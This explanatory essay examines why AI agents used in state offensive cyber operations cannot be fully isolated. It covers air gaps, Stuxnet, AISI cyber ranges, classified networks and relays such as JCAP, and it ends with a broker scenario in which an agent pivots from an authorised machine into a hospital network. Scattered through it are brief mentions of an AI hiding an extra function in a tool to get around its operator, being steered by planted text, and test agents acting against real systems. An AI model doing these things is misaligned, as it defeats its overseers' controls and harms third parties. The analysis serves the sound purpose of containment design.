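# Why an AI used for offensive cyber operations cannot be kept fully isolated from networks

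## What a hacking AI needs from a network, and what isolation would take away

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to break into, spy on or disrupt another party's computer systems, in this case on behalf of a state. Intelligence services and military commands have long run such operations with human staff, and governments now want AI to do part of the work. *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, reports that the White House published a cyber strategy in March 2026 that promises to adopt AI agents for disrupting networks as well as defending them. A state that wants an AI to work on an adversary's network has to leave it some route there. That route weakens the isolation that most owners would want between a program that is good at breaking into computers and any computers that matter.

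An AI model only takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes it information, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A model whose harness lets it use tools and take many steps by itself is an agent. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI and directs its operations. The operator's systems are the computers, accounts and networks that the organisation owns, including those the AI runs on. Full isolation means that no data can pass in either direction between the AI and any outside network. Because the model interacts with the outside world only through its harness, isolating it means restricting what the harness can reach and what can come back through it.

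### How an intrusion proceeds

The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divided a cyberattack into seven stages, called the Cyber Kill Chain. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, use it to ask how much of an attack AI could carry out. In reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target, such as which of its machines can be reached from the internet and who works there. In weaponisation, the attacker makes a tool that fits the weaknesses found. Delivery gets the tool to the target, for instance by email, and exploitation begins when the tool runs and gives the attacker a foothold. Installation makes the foothold last. Command and control opens a channel between the compromised machine and the attacker. In the final stage, actions on objectives, the attacker steals data, disrupts something or pushes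 deeper into the network.

MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a catalogue of intruders' methods from a US research organisation, divides the same process more finely, into fourteen aims. One of them is lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network. Four broader stages are enough for the question of isolation: finding a target, getting in, moving between machines, and taking data or causing an effect. An attacker can make tools offline. Almost everything else involves traffic with the target, and command and control is the connection itself.

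Dubber and Lazar describe an imagined operation in which each step depends on earlier ones. A state tells an agent to disrupt an election in another country. The agent finds the electoral commission's website and the range of internet addresses behind it, then probes the range to see which devices answer. The answers determine which weakness it looks for. If an earlier data breach has already exposed a working password, it logs in instead of breaking in. Once inside, it maps the network and reads the mail and file servers, and only from these can it work out which server and which backups hold the voter registrations. It learns from a stolen document that the commission prints its polling rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers eight days before the vote.

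Without the replies, the operation stops almost at once. The final instruction depended on the printing date, which an outsider could not have known before the break-in succeeded. The example is invented, and in 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the last stage was the hardest to automate. But each step depends on the one before largely regardless of how clever the agent is, and a human team would have had to wait for the same replies.

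### The argument against full isolation

The case can be set out in four steps, of which the last is the conclusion:

1. Operations on live networks are interactive: what the attacker does next depends on what the target's systems have just returned.
2. So data must pass both ways between the AI and the target. Commands go out, and results come home by a return channel.
3. A path that can carry general commands can also carry commands that the operator did not want.
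4. So an operator who uses an AI in live operations can contain it only in part.

US government job descriptions and terminology support the claim that offensive cyber work is interactive. The US Army has advertised on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, for a senior "Interactive On-Net Operator" in a cyber battalion at Fort Gordon, Georgia. *Cyber Operator*, a role description from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, includes navigating networks and reacting to events. The US Committee on National Security Systems publishes the government's glossary of security terms. The glossary (CNSS 2015) defines an "advanced persistent threat", roughly a skilled and well-funded intruder, as one that adapts to the defender's resistance and keeps up "the level of interaction needed to execute its objectives".

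Any attacker, human or AI, has to adapt during an operation because it has never seen the inside of the target network before, the network changes, and its defenders respond. This is a better reason than job titles, which only show how people do the work, since an AI might do it differently. The need to adapt is also a large part of why states want the AI. Just Security describes today's operations as limited by the number of skilled people who can plan a campaign and adapt it in real time, and an AI that could not adapt would not relieve that shortage.

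The second step requires only that data can get from the AI to the target and back. The path need not be direct, fast or permanently open. It could run through a string of intermediate machines, or through a person with a memory stick. The operator can therefore restrict the path in many ways, and most practical containment consists of doing so.

A path that carries one fixed message, such as an order to stop, is easy to police. An intrusion needs a path for commands that nobody can list beforehand, because they depend on how the target responds. The operator can still restrict where those commands go by defining a scope, the set of systems and actions it has authorised, and blocking traffic to any address outside it. That would stop an agent from attacking a hospital in a third country directly, but not from attacking it through the target. Once the agent controls a machine inside the target's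 network, it can send traffic onward from there without passing through the operator's filter.

The return channel also lets an adversary try to steer the model. The agent has to read some of the files and error messages on the target's systems to do its job, and whoever owns those systems decides what those files and messages contain.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists described the general form of this problem half a century ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called the service, on confidential data. The customer wants the result, but also wants to prevent the service from secretly sending the data to the program's owner. Lampson defined confining a program as making it unable to transmit information to any program except its caller. A confined program may well stop working properly,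 but it must not be able to leak data.

A program cannot leak information if it keeps no memory from one run to the next and follows a rule Lampson called total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He dismissed the rule as impractical because even an ordinary program constantly makes requests to the operating system, and these requests can themselves leak information.

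He sorted the leaks he could think of into three kinds. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an outsider can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. His example is the bill, which the owner must see and in which the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. In an example from University of North Carolina lecture notes, a program computes hard for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while an accomplice elsewhere on the machine watches the load go up and down.

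Blocking every channel requires a list of every channel, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to make one for a system of even moderate complexity. He still thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, and where full enforcement was too demanding, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much information a hidden channel could carry. According to lecture slides at Purdue University, the computer scientist Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance.

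Lampson's problem fits a hacking AI imperfectly, and the differences mostly make confinement harder. His customer wanted the program to communicate with nobody else, whereas the operator of a hacking AI wants it to communicate at length with an adversary's network. The agent has little need to send coded signals by varying the processor load, because it has an authorised channel that carries commands. Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels, which he called masking, was to have the caller determine everything the program puts into them. With an agent, the operator would have to decide every command. An approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's permission before it acts, is close to masking by hand. It works to the extent that the person understands the command and has time to consider it, but taking that time gives up some of the speed for which the state wanted an agent.

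Lampson also worried only about information getting out, so his rules do not protect a confined program from hostile text that it reads. The 1973 note therefore supports the third step of the argument but does not quite prove it. It shows that closing every path is hard even when the owner wants them all closed, whereas an operator has to leave the main path open because the job requires it.

### Two apparent exceptions

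A person could carry the AI's output across an air gap. Under the CNSS definition, air-gapped systems have no physical connection, and data crosses between them only manually, under human control. An air gap is therefore not full isolation. A person with a memory stick is still a path between the systems, so the argument's second step holds, although the transfer is slower.

This arrangement mainly sacrifices speed. If an operation needs a thousand exchanges with the target and each crossing takes ten minutes, the carrying alone takes about a week, day and night, during which the defenders can change a password or notice that something is wrong. In practice the AI would be limited to advising human hackers and making tools for them, which may be enough for some purposes. The arrangement also protects less than it seems to, unless the courier can tell what is on the stick. Removable drives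 have carried hostile code into unconnected machines before, and the best-known case also illustrates the other exception.

That exception is a weapon whose makers program every move in advance, so it doesn't need to communicate with them during the attack. Stuxnet, a self-copying program discovered in 2010, was designed to sabotage an industrial plant, probably in Iran, by rewriting the code on the small computers that control its machinery. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an early 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, explains that the computers used to program those controllers were unlikely to have internet access. The makers therefore built every function needed for the sabotage into the program and relied on removable drives for the final step, onto a machine that was never connected to an untrusted network.

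Stuxnet contained no AI, but it shows how much work the approach takes. In an attack scenario that it labels as speculation, Symantec says the attackers first needed the plant's schematics, which an insider or an earlier version of the program may have stolen. They then needed a test installation with the same equipment. The full cycle may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, besides managers and testers. In this scenario, the makers gathered the information they needed from the target beforehand. Stuxnet was not fully cut off after its release either, because on infected machines that had a connection, it contacted a control server from which its makers could send new code.

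Stuxnet also spread well beyond its target. By late September 2010 Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent of the machines were in Iran, leaving about 40,000 elsewhere. Symantec suggests that the attackers may have accepted the wider spread because they needed to reach a computer they could not address directly. A state could keep an AI behind an air gap while it designed such a weapon, but the weapon itself would spread outside, and neither the AI nor its operator could reliably adjust it once it was beyond their reach.

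### What containment is supposed to protect

Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of other people's computers, but Symantec records no harm to its makers' own. Whether that was good containment depends on what one wanted to contain, and discussions of AI security tend to confuse three different things.

The most obvious risk is to the operator's own systems. An agent with intrusion skills might attack the computers it runs on because something there blocks its task, or because text from the target has manipulated it into doing so. A barrier between the agent and the rest of the operator's network protects these systems, and it can stay in place even while the agent has a route to the adversary.

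Third parties are everyone who is neither the operator nor an authorised target. They have no say in how the AI is contained and usually do not know that they depend on that containment. Even simple software has harmed such people on a large scale. Dubber and Lazar point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017 that could not adapt but still caused more than 14 billion dollars of damage worldwide. Isolating the operator's computers does not protect third parties if the harmful traffic leaves through the approved connection.

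Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Dubber and Lazar warn that others could rebuild a military cyber agent from its weights alone, so a single theft could permanently give the capability to an adversary or a criminal group.

Lampson's easier option, limiting how much can leak, suits some of these needs far better than others. If an operator cut an agent's hidden channels to one bit per second, leaking 500 gigabytes of weights would take more than 120,000 years, but leaking a twenty-character password would take under three minutes. The authorised channel is much wider, but because commands are short and stolen documents are long, the operator can tightly limit outgoing traffic and leave incoming traffic open. This gives the weights real protection but third parties almost none, since a damaging command may be only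 a line long.

### Four places to put the AI

Behind an air gap, the AI runs on machines with no network connection to anything outside. It can plan, write tools, study stolen documents and practise on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. If nobody carries data across the gap, the AI is fully isolated, which protects the operator's other systems, third parties and the model's weights, at least from anything the AI might do over a network. The AI can take part in a live operation only as fast as people can carry data in and out.

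A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent inside can reach. Developers often leave it an outlet, a permitted connection to something outside such as a store of software packages, because useful work tends to need such things. The outlet is not supposed to lead to any target, so this arrangement is for building and testing. Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. An outlet to an ordinary server breaks this rule unless the operator has good reason to trust the server to withstand an agent that specializes in breaking into servers.

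An agent can also work behind a relay, an intermediate system that carries its traffic to the target so that the two never connect directly. Unlike full isolation, this allows live operations. The relay gives the operator one place to record the traffic, filter it, hold a command until a person has approved it, or cut the connection. This may be the best compromise for protecting the operator's own systems and the model's weights, which can stay on those systems. It protects third parties less well, because the relay controls only the traffic that passes through it, and an agent that has taken over a machine on the far side can do a good deal from there with a few short, innocent-looking commands.

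A forward-deployed agent runs inside the target's network, on the adversary's machines. Just Security describes small AI models, installed on compromised systems, that make tactical decisions, search the files there and send home only the most valuable, which exposes the operation less than copying everything. They could also continue without outside guidance. This keeps the agent away from the operator's own computers, but it puts the model's weights on hardware belonging to the adversary, who may find and copy them. The largest models need too much storage and computing power to hide easily in someone else's network, so for now the models would probably have to be smaller and weaker. The operator also needs a communication channel to call the agent off, and may lose it. Just Security attributes the rarity of serious escalation between states in cyberspace partly to their ability to pause,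 redirect or abort an operation.

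## Contests, test ranges and classified networks with no route to real targets

An AI can carry out a whole attack behind an air gap if the target is behind it too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged such attacks in public in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, at the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament played only by machines.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final. Each finalist had spent two years on a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds flaws in other programs and writes attacks to exploit them and patches to remove them. DARPA's account of the contest, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, describes a purpose-built network running custom software that nobody had analysed before, in which the organisers had hidden bugs. Each machine had to find its opponents' weaknesses while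 protecting its own software and keeping it running. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the rest of a machine's score was multiplied by its software's availability, so a machine gained little from a patch that stopped a program working.

The competing supercomputers stood on the stage inside an air gap. Their only data link to the outside world was a robot that changed Blu-ray discs. The teams could watch the results from a lounge next to the stage but could not intervene. *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style*, DARPA's diary of the event, explains that the agency had the electricians leave all the cabling in view so that nobody would suspect a hidden input.

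The game ran for 96 rounds, a little over nine hours by the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final. The machines wrote 421 new pieces of security software and found some flaws that the designers of the contest's operating system had not planted. One machine found a version of a notorious bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers on why automatic tools could not find that bug.

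The machines exchanged data with their targets all day, as any attacker must, but they needed no connection outside the building because every target was on the same closed network. The people outside needed only a record of the play, which could be delivered on a disc.

DARPA built the air gap to stop people from tampering with the game. There was much less need to contain the competing machines. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, cautioned in *DARPA*, a US Department of Defense news article from that week, that the prototypes worked only on a very simple research operating system and that the bugs they found were less complex than real ones. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) says their methods also did not carry over to varied software or unfamiliar networks. The winning machine, Mayhem, later played against human teams at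 the hacker conference DEF CON and finished last of 15.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range gives the AI a more realistic target on a closed network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has to steal credentials, move between machines and take programs apart to see how they work along the way.

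AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that a model from Anthropic was the first to finish the range. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", built around industrial equipment. AISI then made a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which two OpenAI models had solved by December.

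| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
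| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The December counts leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short.

The Last Ones contains a chain of weaknesses planted for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used the range. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and received no hints. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the network and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened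 cyber range* (2026).

All of this happened without internet access, according to AISI statements quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI also said that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to the range's internal systems than intended, though they still had no login credentials. This made the test somewhat easier but did no other harm, since the systems they reached belonged to the range. But AISI had built the network with help from SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its security design. If specialists can misconfigure an inner boundary, an operator should not assume that the outer one works as planned. AISI has also run tests with internet access, to give agents the tools an attacker would have. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating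 dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents acted against real systems in a few of those runs.

The range results show that an AI can practise a long, interactive intrusion without any route to the outside, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a defended live network. AISI's two earlier ranges have no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. They also start after the attacker has got in, so they skip a step that Nick Polk, a White House budget office official responsible for federal cybersecurity, stressed in MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*: "The first thing you have to do is get into the network."

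Zero Energy closes part of the gap by running automated protection on its machines, but no security team watches for intruders or responds to them. AISI also switched off one of Windows' own defences because it worked badly in the simulation. The network is small, has no real users and uses no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Peter Haigh of the NCSC therefore warned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, against reading the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

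Evasion may be the models' main weakness, and it matters a great deal to a state that wants to spy on an adversary for months. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model had an average success rate of 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94 and 51 percent, so the newer model had improved at attacking but barely at evasion.

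AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally stop them from helping with attacks, so its results may overstate what a member of the public could do with them. This is less of a concern for a state, which is unlikely to choose a model that refuses to help with attacks.

A state could use a range to compare models, test tools and rehearse an operation. To rehearse against a particular adversary, though, it needs enough information about that adversary's network to build a copy. Stuxnet's makers probably had the same problem with an industrial plant, but a company network changes much faster, so a copy of one would start to go out of date as soon as it was finished. With a range, some of the contact with the target can happen earlier and be made by other people or systems, but it is still necessary.

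### Models on top-secret networks

Governments also keep large working networks apart from the internet, and the United States now wants to run advanced commercial AI models on its own. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises a May 2026 Politico report, based on three people familiar with the effort, that the US military's Cyber Command had set up a task force for this purpose. The task force also covers the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency that shares its chief with Cyber Command. It is to assess how models from Silicon Valley companies can run safely on the most highly classified, or "high-side", systems. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

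The same month, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* says these agreements opened the way to making the companies' models available on classified systems, including top-secret ones. It also mentions June press reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations. This account is second-hand, and a model could support such operations without accessing a target itself.

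Much intelligence work needs no route to a target. Defense One (2026) quotes an official who expects analysts to use AI soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information, which can now take days or weeks. The AI would read what others have collected and write an assessment. It could also help plan an intrusion by reading captured documents and suggesting which machine to attack first.

Keeping a classified network off the internet does not isolate an AI on it, because the network has many other users. Roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the top-secret network that US intelligence agencies share. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued at a conference covered by the trade publication ExecutiveGov that without clear limits on what an autonomous system may do, one such system's actions could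 affect every connected network.

Most of those organisations are third parties, and another agency's decision to install the AI exposes them. The internet boundary keeps the AI away from foreign hospitals and software companies, which is a major benefit, but it leaves the AI among computers that hold some of the United States' most sensitive information. For the operator's own side, this could be worse than giving the AI a narrow path to an adversary from an otherwise empty sandbox.

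It is hard to judge from public evidence how likely an agent would be to get far on such a network. Zero Energy's agents started without credentials and gained administrative control in every completed run, but nobody was defending that network, whereas the agencies presumably have people monitoring theirs. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on ordinary passwords and permissions to contain an agent with those skills on a shared network.

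The choice of model adds some uncertainty. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes the command's chief AI officer, who said it wanted to be able to swap between models from any supplier, in case its operators asked for "an open-source made-in-China model". This makes military sense because the best model may change every few months. But the command would then need barriers that work even if it knows little about the model's training. In practice, that means a sandbox inside the classified network, where the agent can reach only the files and machines it needs for the job.

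### Letting the AI advise and people attack

With such a sandbox, an operator could try using the AI only as an adviser. The AI would look for flaws, write code and plan the operation, and people would carry it out from other computers. They would then tell the AI what happened and ask what to do next. The AI would never have a network connection to the target.

An isolated AI keeps a good share of the benefit. To look for a flaw in a commercial product, it needs a copy of the product, which the operator can usually buy. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, said in ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* that AI agents now cut the time needed for reconnaissance and building attack tools from months or years to minutes and seconds. He was arguing for faster defences, and his claim seems optimistic next to the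 median of 15 hours on Zero Energy. Even so, an isolated AI can save the most time during preparation. An operation that takes a long time to prepare, as Stuxnet did, could gain a great deal from an AI that never left its sandbox.

The model's weights are also fairly safe, because people take out only the code and plans they choose. Third parties are safe from anything the AI might do over a live connection. The safety of the operator's other systems depends on the sandbox and on what people bring into it, since a hostile file carried in by hand can steer the AI as well as one sent over a network.

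Limiting the AI to advice would slow an operation once it is under way. Zero Energy's agents succeeded by running experiments on the network and acting on the results. If they could only advise, a person would have to run each experiment and bring back the result while the agent waited. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's research institute for cyber operations, expect attacks to move as fast as a model produces text, which is too fast for people to direct. If the defenders also use AI, a weakness may be gone before a team that relays questions and results can exploit it.

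Relying on people to execute the AI's plans also limits how many operations can run at once. A hundred copies of an AI can plan a hundred intrusions, but each still needs a skilled person to carry it out. An operator could run more operations by hiring less skilled people to type whatever the AI suggests, but nobody would then understand the commands well enough to stop a bad one. The AI would effectively be running the operation, at the speed of human typing.

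These drawbacks may be acceptable for patient espionage against a few important targets. Human teams already work at human speed, and an adviser that finds more useful flaws would make them more effective without slowing them down. The arrangement looks much worse for a state that wants to break into hundreds of networks in the first hours of a war.

Even if the AI is kept on an isolated network, people will end up running its code outside that network, and the code will carry out the AI's decisions about which machines to infect, when to stop and what to delete. Like Stuxnet, it needs no connection to its author to do this. If the AI made a mistake in the part of such a program that limits its spread, the air gap around the AI would not protect the people whose machines the program infected.

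This could happen without any bad intention on the AI's part, since it might misunderstand the scope or be steered by an adversary's document. An AI that did want to get around its operator could hide an extra function in an otherwise working tool, and staff would then carry the tool across the air gap.

Reviewers can read the code first, but this works better for a short script than for a large attack tool. Experts miss things even in systems they designed. DARPA's contestants found flaws that the makers of the contest software had not intended, and AISI's agents found ways through a network even though its builders had tried to leave none. Looking for a hidden function differs somewhat from looking for a security flaw, but both are hard because a reviewer must work out everything a complicated system might do.

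An operator can also run the code on a range before using it. This is a good way to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a program that spreads too fast or deletes the wrong files, but it is less good at revealing behaviour that depends on the real target, because the range will differ from that target in ways nobody knows about. Code can be triggered by a date or a particular machine, and a trial without that trigger will show nothing wrong.

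An AI can do less through code alone than through a live connection. Unless the program contains a model or fetches new instructions, it can only follow the plan it was written with. The operator can keep a copy, examine it after something goes wrong and refuse to release the next version, but these advantages depend on the program being unable to adapt. When the target's defenders change something and the tool stops working, someone has to report the failure to the AI, wait for a repair, check it and deploy the new version. A state in a hurry will want to avoid these delays by connecting the AI directly to the deployed tool.

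## The US Joint Common Access Platform and the use of relays

Armed forces already have a version of this problem with human hackers. A soldier who breaks into a foreign network from a military base needs a connection to it, and the military does not want the network's owners to trace that connection back to the base. US Cyber Command's solution is the Joint Common Access Platform (JCAP). According to DefenseScoop's *US Cyber Command requests nearly $90M for offensive platform*, it allows the military's cyber operators to connect to targets "beyond friendly firewalls".

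### What is public about the platform

JCAP is one of the systems in Cyber Command's Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. It is used to execute offensive operations, according to DefenseScoop's *US Cyber Command beginning to examine next-generation weapons platform*. Other systems in the architecture handle training, data and command. The armed services used to have their own platforms for offensive operations, and Cyber Command wanted them all to move to a shared one by 2024.

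The most informative public description of JCAP is a short passage in Cyber Command's fiscal 2024 budget request, quoted by DefenseScoop. The command called JCAP a "protected, managed, orchestrated environment" for delivering cyber effects "against approved targets", and wrote that it lets the force operate "while managing detection and attribution". Attribution means working out who is behind an attack. The wording suggests that the hackers work in an environment separate from other military networks, and that their traffic does not openly come from an American base. It also suggests that something checks the traffic's destination, but it is unclear from the passage whether that is software or a commander's order.

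That request was also the first to give a public figure for JCAP, $89.4 million. Until then the Pentagon had classified the funding, and outsiders knew little more than that the Army ran the programme and that ManTech had won a $265 million contract in 2020 to support it. The same budget line included another $80.7 million, nearly half the total, for "Other Cyber Operations Infrastructure", with no further details. A year later, US Cyber Command's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) requested $154.4 million for the whole line.

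An older budget document, the US Air Force's *Cyber Operations Technology Development*, hints at JCAP's design. Its plans for fiscal 2020 include "cross-domain solutions" that automate the flow of data from an "access platform" to a "data repository". A cross-domain solution connects networks with different security levels and checks what passes between them. The passage does not name JCAP, but it describes a sensible way to protect an operator's networks. The hackers work on one network, and whatever they collect is checked before it reaches the others.

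Auditors have also had trouble assessing the platform. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covered JCAP in a November 2020 review, *Defense Acquisitions*. It could not fully assess the programme because JCAP had not yet entered the formal acquisition process, according to FedScoop's news report on the review, *GAO*. Officials told the auditors that the wider architecture was "only loosely an architecture". GAO summarised JCAP's purpose as "mission enablement", a very broad term, as quoted in C4ISRNET's *US Cyber Command's capability efforts lack clarity, says government watchdog* (2020). In its second review, *Cyber Command Needs to Develop Metrics to Assess Warfighting Capabilities* (2022), GAO called for better ways to measure what the systems could do.

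JCAP delivered its first usable version in the year before the 2024 request. The latest public assessment, *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, comes from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) and covers fiscal 2025. JCAP went through several cyber resilience tests that year, but DOT&E published no results. Nobody tested the architecture as a whole, and DOT&E had too little data to evaluate how well it would hold up under attack. Officials with clearance may know more, since DOT&E's previous annual report announced a classified study of the architecture for early 2025. That report's list of the architecture's parts included "JCWA's access component" without naming it.

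It is also not public whether AI agents will work through JCAP. Cyber Command has asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Given the size of that request, the command presumably wants some of the AI to reach targets, and JCAP is an obvious place to start because it already separates human hackers from their targets.

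### A relay for an AI, part by part

In a relay for an AI, the model and its harness could run in an enclave, a closed section of the operator's network with only one exit. The exit would lead to a broker, a program that checks each request from the agent and forwards or refuses it. Machines outside the operator's network would carry approved traffic to the target and bring back the replies. A log would record the requests, the broker's decisions and the replies.

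The enclave protects the rest of the operator's network. Before an operation starts, staff can test this protection by trying to reach other computers from inside the enclave. They can also have the enclave measure how much data leaves, to help protect the model's weights. They can limit what the agent could give away by putting only the documents it needs into the enclave. But the enclave cannot screen out unwise requests.

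The broker can check each request's destination and protocol, the rules two computers follow to exchange a certain kind of data, such as web pages or remote logins. It can also limit how many requests the agent makes and hold some until a person approves them. If the agent leaves encryption to the broker, the broker can also read the agent's commands and refuse one that would wipe a disk. Otherwise, it can read little more than each request's address and size.

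A more complex broker could analyze what each command would do, but it would also be easier to break, and a misbehaving agent would have to break the broker to get out of the enclave. A small program that compares addresses with a list contains fewer flaws to exploit than a large one that interprets arbitrary commands. The operator has to choose between the two or use both, with the simple one last.

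The outside machines mainly serve to hide the operator, but they can also check the destination a second time, so that one mistake in the broker's list doesn't open up the whole internet. The adversary may well find or seize these machines, so they should not hold the model's weights, secret documents or anything that could be traced back to the enclave.

Relays can hide a state's hackers for a long time. The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks* describes an alleged Chinese espionage operation that had run since 2018 when US authorities disrupted it in August 2026. The authorities allege that a company in Nanjing provided offensive cyber services to customers including China's army and Ministry of State Security. The hackers' activity blended into ordinary consumer traffic, but Damon Rouse, an engineer at the US technology firm Lumen who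 studied the operation, pointed out that paying customers leave a paper trail. The authorities also blocked three internet domains linked to the company.

Sharing relays between operations saves money, but one discovery can expose every operation that uses them. An operator that uses an AI agent would also lose control over the agent's work if it lost its relays. Any program the agent had left running on the target's machines would continue unsupervised.

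The log records everything that passes through the relay, including replies from the target that may contain text written to manipulate the agent. It cannot prevent an incident, but without it the operator may never find out what went wrong. The log has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs for AI cyber operations so that officials can review incidents promptly.

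### One-way transfer devices

Some networks use a much stronger barrier than a broker. A one-way transfer device, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other. The sensor's end has nothing that can emit light, so even an agent that is very good at finding software flaws can't send data back through the fibre.

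If the device points inward, an operator can use it to bring stolen documents into a secret network. An AI there could read the documents as they arrived, and it could not leak anything back through the device. But it also could not request another document or try a password, because the device would block any outgoing command.

If the device points outward, the AI can send commands but cannot see their effects, so it would have to attack without feedback, much as Stuxnet did. The operator would also give up the protection for its secrets. Even an ordinary login would fail, because most internet connections begin with a short exchange in which each machine waits for the other to reply. Software on the far side of the device could handle that exchange for the AI, but the AI still would not see what was on the machine it had entered.

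An operator could install two one-way devices, one for each direction. Together they form a two-way path, so the agent can work interactively again. The operator can also inspect each direction separately and keep the outgoing one very narrow. But the outgoing channel for commands removes the guarantee that nothing can leave, which was the attraction of a one-way device.

One-way devices are more useful if the operator divides the work between two AI systems. The first is kept with the state's secrets behind a device that only lets data in, and it reads everything the operation collects. The second runs in the relay's enclave and has a live connection to the target, but holds only the information it needs for the next part of the job. An adversary who manipulated the second system could therefore learn very little from it. People would have to carry advice from the first system to the second,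 so this arrangement also suits patient espionage best.

### What the broker can see after a break-in

To see how far a broker can enforce a scope, suppose that a state authorises an operation against a foreign ministry with a block of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. The broker permits traffic only to those addresses, and only by two protocols, one for encrypted web traffic and one for remote logins. The most common kind of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the broker blocks all but about one in 17 million of them.

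The agent finds the address of a mail server outside the block and tries to contact it. The server isn't on the broker's list, so the broker refuses the request and records the attempt. It does this whether the agent misunderstood its orders, followed a planted instruction or had some purpose of its own. An operator should have a check like this because it works without knowing the agent's reasons.

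Next, the agent logs in to machine 40 in the block with a stolen password. The broker lets the traffic through because the address and protocol are both on the list. This is what the state wanted if the list is right, but the broker cannot tell who is using the address. If the ministry gave up that address last month and a charity now has it, the broker has authorised the agent to break into the charity's machine.

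Machine 40 also has a link to a hospital network, because the same contractor maintains both. The agent tells machine 40 to connect to the hospital and starts exploring its network. This instruction passes through the broker as a short message over the remote login protocol, just like the fifty messages before it. The connection to the hospital starts at machine 40 and uses the ministry's own link, so none of it goes through the relay. The hospital's files also come back from machine 40.

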